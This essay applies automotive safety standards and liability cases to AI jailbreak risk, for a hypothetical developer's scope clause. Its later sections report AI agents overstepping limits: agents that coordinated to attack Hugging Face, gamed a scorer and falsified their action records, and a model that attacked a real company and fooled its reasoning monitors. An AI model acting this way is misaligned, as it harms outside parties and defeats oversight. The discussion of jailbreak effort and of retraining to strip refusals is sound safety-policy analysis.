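Tarn should be wary of the first score, however, because it compares the jailbreak with whatever tools exist on the day. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a flaw that defenders can now find and patch too, but much less sense for a poisonous gas, which is just as deadly when five assistants can explain it as when one can. If every developer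 measured its jailbreaks against its rivals' weakest safeguards, each could score 0 and no one would have to reopen a claim. Tarn should measure the help its assistant gives against a fixed baseline, such as what a chemistry graduate could find without AI on the day Tarn signed the clause.

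## Whether regulators and courts accept a stated exclusion

Tarn's clause excludes anyone who needs more than 1,000 hours of work to find a jailbreak. If such a person finds one anyway, makes the gas and kills people, Tarn can point to the clause, but the regulator, the jury and the victims never agreed to it. Carmakers face the same problem with the many exclusions in their owner's manuals, and Tesla has had to defend its own before both a regulator and a jury.

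### Tesla's manual and the regulator

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. In the manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla limited the steering feature to use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". It told drivers not to use the feature on city streets or where pedestrians might be present, and warned of serious injury or death. This is a rather good scope clause because it specifies the roads, the user and the consequence. But the car still let drivers turn the feature on when they were on two-lane county roads.

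NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in May 2016. It closed that case without identifying a defect trend, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. It opened another investigation in 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) states that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable.

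The same document shows that drivers misused the car by not watching the road while still passing Tesla's test for attention. In eleven of the crashes with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact.

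NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the outcome. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were too thin. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet tarmac.
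- In 111, the driver had switched off the steering without meaning to, and the car left the road.

The agency concluded that weak checks on the driver, combined with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, had "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

These counts are not crash rates. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) acknowledges that counts from different makers are hard to compare, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, while most other makers wait for customers to report a crash. The data also omit drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash. The agency instead relied partly on how long the hazard had been visible, which was at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes it could time. This is good evidence that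 drivers were not watching, but weaker evidence about how much of their inattention Autopilot caused.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built with the steering feature for the US market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) concedes that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also says that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The recall software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when the feature was used away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but it did not block the feature on unsuitable roads.

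Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how many drivers now watch the road.

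### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system had capped his speed at 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

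Several facts favored Tesla. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He had not read the manual's warnings. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he could have crashed the same way without Autopilot, and that blocking the system on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, the engineer Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

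The facts about McGee's earlier driving were much worse for Tesla. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip because the driver is inattentive. He often pulled over and shifted into park and back into drive to restore Autopilot. Tesla's systems had recorded this, and the company had neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use. A model developer that bans an account and lets the same person open another a minute later would be in a similar position, particularly if its logs linked the two accounts.

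Tesla asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to decide the case without a jury. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* rejected most of that request in June 2025. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers expect, and the test covers both the intended use and any other use the maker could reasonably foresee. A use that the manual forbids can still be foreseeable, so the exclusion did not end the design claim. McGee's fault did not end it either, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause.

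The judge, Beth Bloom, treated the messages on the car's screen as instructions, which do not satisfy a duty to warn, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death. The manual's wording appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". A driver's failure to read such a warning ordinarily defeats the claim, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to reach, and Bloom left that question to the jury. She also held that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious than the danger of driving while distracted, especially after Tesla's chief executive had publicly called such cars safer than human drivers.

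That order decided only that a jury could hear the claims. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensatory damages plus $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025).

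Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) puts the manufacturers' argument well. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its year, and the Chamber argues that in 2019 few cars blocked driver assistance by location or watched the driver with a camera. It also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions, and that companies may leave out a useful feature if including it obliges them to add every related safeguard.

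The plaintiffs answer that General Motors was already restricting its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. That seems to address location blocking well and braking not at all. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or cut the punitive part to three times the compensation, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. Even with that cut, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The verdict may not survive, so it shows developers what a jury can do with a stated exclusion but is not settled law.

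Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his car hit a parked fire truck. Before that settlement, a California judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let misrepresentation claims proceed, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026). The terms are confidential, and the settlement does not establish whether Tesla was at fault.

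### When the foreseeable actor is a thief

Unlike McGee, who meant no harm, the people who stole Hyundai and Kia cars meant to break the law, which makes them closer to the users model developers worry about. For about a decade, both companies sold many cars in the US without an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, found that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other makers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's. Videos showing how to start the cars with simple tools then spread on social media. Copying the method would score close to 0 on the attack potential scale.

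By February 2023, NHTSA had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. The companies offered free software updates for about 8.3 million cars. A group of state attorneys general wanted a compulsory recall, but NHTSA declined to seek one. It had found neither a safety defect nor a breach of the federal theft-protection standard, which did not cover criminals breaking open the steering column. NHTSA did not apply to thieves the reasoning it had used to hold Tesla responsible for inattentive drivers.

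The civil courts gave the companies less protection. In November 2023, a federal judge in California allowed a group of cities to pursue negligence and public nuisance claims over the thefts, despite the thieves' criminal intent. The companies also agreed to a consumer settlement worth roughly $200 million. In December 2025 they settled with 35 states, promising to provide free metal reinforcements for the ignition and to fit immobilisers, which the regulator had never required, on all future US cars. The ruling and settlements did not establish that the companies were liable.

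### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

European law sets out the duty before anyone is hurt. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. Like Guide 51, this definition does not exclude people who mean harm.

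Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use, and adopt measures against them. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. Article 13 also requires the provider to describe in the instructions foreseeable misuse that may create risks, but describing the misuse does not replace the duties under Article 9.

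These duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Cars largely fall under their own approval rules instead. The Act originally applied the duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's "digital omnibus", proposed in November 2025, delays this to as late as 2 December 2027, and to as late as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

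A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, so the misuse definition does not apply to it directly. Its developer has separate duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. For the most capable models, these include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. Tarn would still have that duty if it declared poisonous gas out of scope.

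Elsewhere in the Act, a stated exclusion can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. That depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. If Tarn states that nobody may use its assistant to screen job applicants, this helps keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. An advertisement showing a recruiter using it that way would undermine the statement.

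### The misuse defence for a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and his unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use of the product. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These allegations and defences are not court findings.

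"Unauthorised" is the easiest part of this defence to support, because the terms are in writing. "Unforeseeable" is much harder to support, because teenagers use chatbots and people in distress confide in them. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That statement came after the death, so it does not prove what the company knew beforehand, but it would make the same defence harder to argue in a later case. The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested presenting such questions as fiction. If so, the user got round the safeguard by following the product's advice, which would be hard to call misuse.

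California's suit against OpenAI raises foreseeability without involving misuse by a customer. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that the state had sued on the 16th, alleging that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In early December the case was less than three weeks old and the allegation was still unproven. OpenAI was running the agents in its own evaluation, so it can hardly argue that a customer broke the terms, and a scope clause that lists only human attackers would not help it either.

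### What the clause is worth in law

Written exclusions did help Tesla somewhat, since the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to a driver who had ignored them. A developer can also use an exclusion clause to show that it considered a risk, chose a reasonable limit and tested up to it. The clause may also bind the developer's own customers as a term of their contract. But Benavides Leon had not agreed to anything in Tesla's manual, and anyone killed by Tarn's gas would probably never have opened an account.

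A developer should exclude a foreseeable use only after asking what the product does when someone tries it. If a reasonable control would block the use, the developer should build it, as General Motors did with its road restrictions. If no such control exists, the developer should record why, along with what it does to limit the harm. Tarn can't stop every attacker who has 1,000 hours, but it can ban accounts and shorten the time that any jailbreak they share keeps working.

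Recording a retained risk can hurt a company in court. In item 7, Tarn admits that it foresaw a successful attack and released the assistant anyway, and a plaintiff's lawyer would use that admission against it. Leaving it out would probably still be a mistake, though Tarn's lawyers might well advise it. The company's logs and test reports would reveal the same knowledge without the reasons for accepting the risk, much as Tesla's records revealed the 23 strikeouts. But no court in these cases had a document like Tarn's, so the idea that a jury would give credit for candour is a guess.

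The record puts the company at most risk when the company stops reading it. If Tarn's logs show a group getting close to a universal jailbreak after 300 hours, the reason in item 7 no longer holds, and from that day the clause is evidence against Tarn unless the company acts.

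## Where the comparison with cars fails

The car standards already fit self-driving cars badly. Koopman and Widen attribute this to the missing driver, who used to handle surprises, keep the car within its limits, make room for fire engines and obey the law. ISO 26262, for example, still rates controllability, which is hard to apply to a car with no driver. They also doubt that engineers can fix the old definitions by interpreting them more broadly, because a company that only wants to comply will choose whichever interpretation costs least.

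Like a self-driving car, a language model has no driver. Users often read only the final answer, and an agent (a model that carries out a long task with software tools) may take hundreds of steps that nobody watches. A developer who applies the car rules to a language model therefore faces the problems of self-driving cars, plus some that cars do not have.

### No operating domain

A car function has an operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. Tesla plainly did not intend drivers to use Autopilot on county roads, for example, and engineers could ask how drivers might end up doing so.

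Tarn's general assistant has no such boundary. People use it for wedding speeches, tax questions and chemistry homework. Guide 51 defines intended use by common practice when a product has no instructions, but common practice for a general assistant covers almost anything people type. Tarn's usage policy forbids some uses, but that doesn't make every other use intended. When a user asks for something the policy doesn't mention, nobody can tell whether Tarn intended that use or failed to think of it.

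Tarn can avoid stating what the assistant is for by making a separate claim for each kind of harm. Its clause on poisonous gas, for example, starts from the harm and works back to the people who might cause it. This makes the method work for any harm that a developer can name.

It does much less for harms that nobody has named. Koopman and Widen warn that road hazards may be "heavy-tailed", meaning that much of the risk comes from many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose an assistant could contribute to 2,000 kinds of serious harm, each occurring once in 1,000 years. Together they would cause two disasters a year, and a developer with 20 excellent claims, each addressing one kind of harm, would have covered 1% of them. These numbers are invented, and a sensible developer would do better than 1% by starting with the most likely harms. SOTIF has carmakers look for unknown hazards, but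 it assumes they will find enough of them before the car goes on sale. Koopman and Widen think this may be impossible. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, which allows for considerable uncertainty at release and requires manufacturers to track safety indicators and correct problems afterwards.

They would also remove the operating domain from the definition of a safety case, so that a car must still behave acceptably outside its limits. But the car may not detect that it is outside them. If the training images contained too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A language model can fail in the same way on a dangerous request that resembles nothing in its training. Tarn could tell the assistant to refuse everything that no claim covers, but then it would refuse the wedding speech and might still miss the dangerous request.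 For unlisted harms, Tarn can promise little more than to watch its logs and respond quickly.

### Almost no accident record

Carmakers can set a target for accidents per kilometre because people have driven and crashed cars for over a century. Catastrophic misuse of language models has almost no record, and a short record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If disasters happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. At 95% confidence, three years without a disaster only just rule out a rate of one a year, but not one every two years. Each new model also makes the earlier record less relevant, since a more capable model may help people whom the last one could not.

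Near misses are slightly more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei also mentioned concerning results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. He was defending Anthropic's record against a critic, and blocked attempts make its safeguards look good. Still, his statement is a good reason to distrust any estimate of zero would-be attackers. It does not give a rate, because "potential" attempts may include innocent ones and nobody knows how many attempts Anthropic missed.

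Rating effort instead, as ISO/SAE do for cars, avoids the need for a frequency. But Tarn cannot work out from a score of 25 whether to expect one death a century or fifty a year, so it cannot add that risk to its other risks or weigh it against the good the assistant does. Tarn still has to guess how many people would spend 1,000 hours on a jailbreak, but at least it has to do so openly when it sets the limit on effort.

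Koopman and Widen give a reason to want such limits even where good statistics exist. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it, so Koopman and Widen define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is an acceptable total risk. "No universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours" can serve as another. A reviewer can check whether a model meets it without estimating the total risk, but can't check whether 1,000 is the right number that way.

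Developers can use the lack of an incident record as an excuse only for rare harms. An assistant with millions of users will state many wrong drug doses and give many distressing replies, and its developer can count those much as a carmaker counts crashes.

### Attackers who borrow their skill

The attack potential scale gives up to 8 points for expertise because experts are scarce, an assumption that AI agents are making doubtful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take humans weeks.

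Break-ins provide more direct evidence. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that four of its models had got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with one copy of the model working alone. A human team that needed two months and several kinds of expert for such a break-in would score 25 for time and expertise, which means very low feasibility. A layman who set an agent the same task and waited 34 hours would score 1, which means high feasibility. (The human team is invented.)

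These models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions, so the layman would first need an unprotected model of similar ability. The incidents are also stronger evidence of what agents can do than of what criminals have done with them. The loss of scarcity is easier to see for jailbreaks, because AISI has automated the search for them and Timm and colleagues found some by combining known techniques at random.

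A developer can respond by rating every attack again whenever the tools improve. In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) drew on their work with carmakers and suppliers and found that the car standard is not explicit about updating a risk assessment, although UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep theirs current. They propose a permanent process in which engineers check whether each new weakness fits an attack path they already know. If it does, the engineers change that path's rating if necessary; otherwise, they have overlooked a threat and must add it. But a new AI tool can make dozens of paths easier on the same day, so a model developer would often have to rate the whole list again.

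The units of attacker effort also need to change. In item 3 of its clause, Tarn promises that nobody will find a universal jailbreak with "1,000 hours of work in total", but it doesn't specify whether AI agents' hours count. If they do, the promise is nearly worthless, because 1,200 agents would use up 1,000 hours in 50 minutes. If they don't, a reader may think that Tarn has promised to withstand unlimited machine effort. Tarn should count only human hours, let the $50,000 limit cap machine effort, and list the AI tools the attacker has, including Tarn's own assistant and every model that the public can buy or download on the day of the test.

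With those changes, effort remains a usable measure, but each rating stays valid for less time. Tarn's claim runs until 31 July 2027, about eight months after its tests on weapons chemists. That now looks too long unless Tarn actually retests whenever a better tool appears.

### Weights that anyone can retrain

Tarn's clause covers a model on Tarn's own servers. If Tarn released the weights, people could run the model on their own computers, without the classifiers or the bans, and could retrain it until it stopped refusing. Most of the clause would then fail:

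| Promise in Tarn's clause | After Tarn releases the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests almost never get useful help | True only of copies that nobody has retrained |
| Nobody finds a universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours | Largely irrelevant, since retraining can remove the refusals |
| No jailbreak works for more than three days | Impossible to keep, since Tarn cannot repair other people's copies |
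| Professional weapons chemists gain nothing | May survive, since Tarn tested the model without safeguards |

Cars have a mild version of this problem, because owners have unlimited access to their own vehicles and some reprogram the engine. But each modification affects only one car, and the manufacturer can still update most of the others, as Tesla did in its recall. UNECE requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a vehicle type for attacks after production stops, until no vehicle of that type is still running. Developers who release a model's weights cannot see how people use the copies, and some copies may always exist.

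A developer could score retraining as one more attack path, but the difficulty of retraining would not protect anyone for long. The first person to retrain the model might need some skill, a few weeks and a rented computer, and the developer could try to make this harder. That person can then post the retrained copy online, where others can download it without any skill, just as with a published jailbreak.

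A better reply is to claim instead that the model lacks the ability, whoever holds the weights. To support this claim, the developer could remove dangerous knowledge before release, then give a test team the weights and let the team retrain the model with the same budget as the attacker. The developer can make the claim if chemistry graduates get no measurable help with the gas from the retrained model. The test includes retraining because an attacker could also train the model on chemistry texts and restore some of the knowledge the developer removed.

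The car rules are of limited use once a developer releases a model's weights. They can still help the developer describe the test team's skill, time and money, but they offer no replacement for the safeguards that remain on the developer's server. A developer who later learns that the test was too easy can withdraw the safety claim, but people will still have copies of the model.

### When the model does the harm

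In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

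Anthropic's four incidents were smaller. Its models had instructions to break into fictional targets, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, treating it as part of the exercise.

Nobody misused these systems in SOTIF's sense, because the testers used them much as intended. Hugging Face suffered an attack, but ISO/SAE define an attacker as a person, group or organisation, and no person chose the target. Even a scope clause that classified and rated every person would have left these agents out.

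A defender of the car standards could reasonably reply that an agent that attacks the wrong company is another functional insufficiency under SOTIF, like the camera that misreads a road sign. Engineers would look for the conditions that trigger the behaviour, such as an impossible task, and change the design.

The comparison works up to a point. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves, which they cannot do for terrorists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%. The rate in ordinary use should be far lower, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the safeguards against hacking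 were off.

Unlike a camera, a capable agent may look for ways around the safeguards. The agents in OpenAI's test studied how to alter the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Anthropic later ran some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in, and those that read the model's reasoning missed it because they accepted its claim that the targets were simulated. The same bad argument caused both the model's own judgement and these monitors to fail, so an engineer who multiplied their failure rates as if they were independent would have badly overestimated the protection.

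Testing a language model is also less reliable than testing a camera. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When it later simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the 30% figure to predict their behaviour in the real world.

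Some security specialists think this overstates the role of the agents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, but adds that a model should behave properly when other protections fail.

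If containment is the main protection, the attack potential method becomes useful again. A developer can treat the agent as an attacker with expert skill and an insider's access, and test how long the barriers hold. Containment is more practical in a test laboratory, which can do without the internet, than in a product, because customers who want an agent to answer their email or repair their servers have to give it access to systems outside the barriers.

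Harm by the assistant acting on its own needs a separate claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats harm from its models' own behaviour as a separate threat model from chemical and biological weapons, and supports its conclusion with a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that precautions would probably limit harm from misbehaviour nobody has noticed. These claims concern what the model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it. None of their headings mentions time, expertise or equipment, and only the claims about precautions have much in common with an attacker rating. Tarn should therefore state in its list of exclusions that the clause covers only harm by people, and name the document that covers harm by the assistant acting on its own.

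### Who checks the claim

A carmaker can choose its own rating method, but in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155 it must show the result to an approval authority that can stop it from selling the car. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the carmaker's risk assessment and then tests a vehicle to see whether the documented protections exist. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker left out a threat on the regulation's list, tested too little or supplied too little information. The carmaker must disclose enough for these checks even when that includes trade secrets, and the authority keeps the material confidential. The certificate for the carmaker's security management lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. The carmaker must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

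The list of threats includes staff who abuse their access to back-end servers and owners tricked into loading malicious software, so a carmaker cannot drop insiders from its analysis by editing a footnote.

The authority concentrates its tests on the risks that the manufacturer has rated as high, so it may never test an attack path that the manufacturer wrongly rated as "very low". Even so, the manufacturer has to persuade someone outside the company before it can sell the car.

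Language model developers mostly assess their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the rules in California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose these risks themselves. Even an honest company can miss a great deal this way. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. An outside tester might have found the gap sooner.

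Anthropic does invite outside reviews, and they have been critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk from the models' own behaviour was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

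The terms of that review would be strange for a car. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Access has since improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact the review, but METR could disclose any redactions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

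None of these findings could keep a model off the market. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest. METR's published criticism suggests that its staff are willing to displease Anthropic, but they still depend on its permission, whereas a car approval authority can look again next year without the manufacturer's consent. Amodei has promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would help them see more but wouldn't let them block a release.

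Illinois will come a little closer to the car model. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (DLA Piper, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue and the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas a carmaker without approval cannot sell the car.

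The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law on developers' safety frameworks. This will probably involve checking whether a company did what it promised in its framework, much more than whether it promised enough. If the company promises to withstand "realistic" attackers, the auditor will have little to check. If it promises to withstand attackers with 1,000 human hours, $50,000 and 20 accounts, the auditor can ask for the test records and count the hours. A precise scope clause can't supply an independent auditor or give one any power, but without it even a powerful auditor would have to rely on the developer's account of which attackers the safeguards were supposed to stop.
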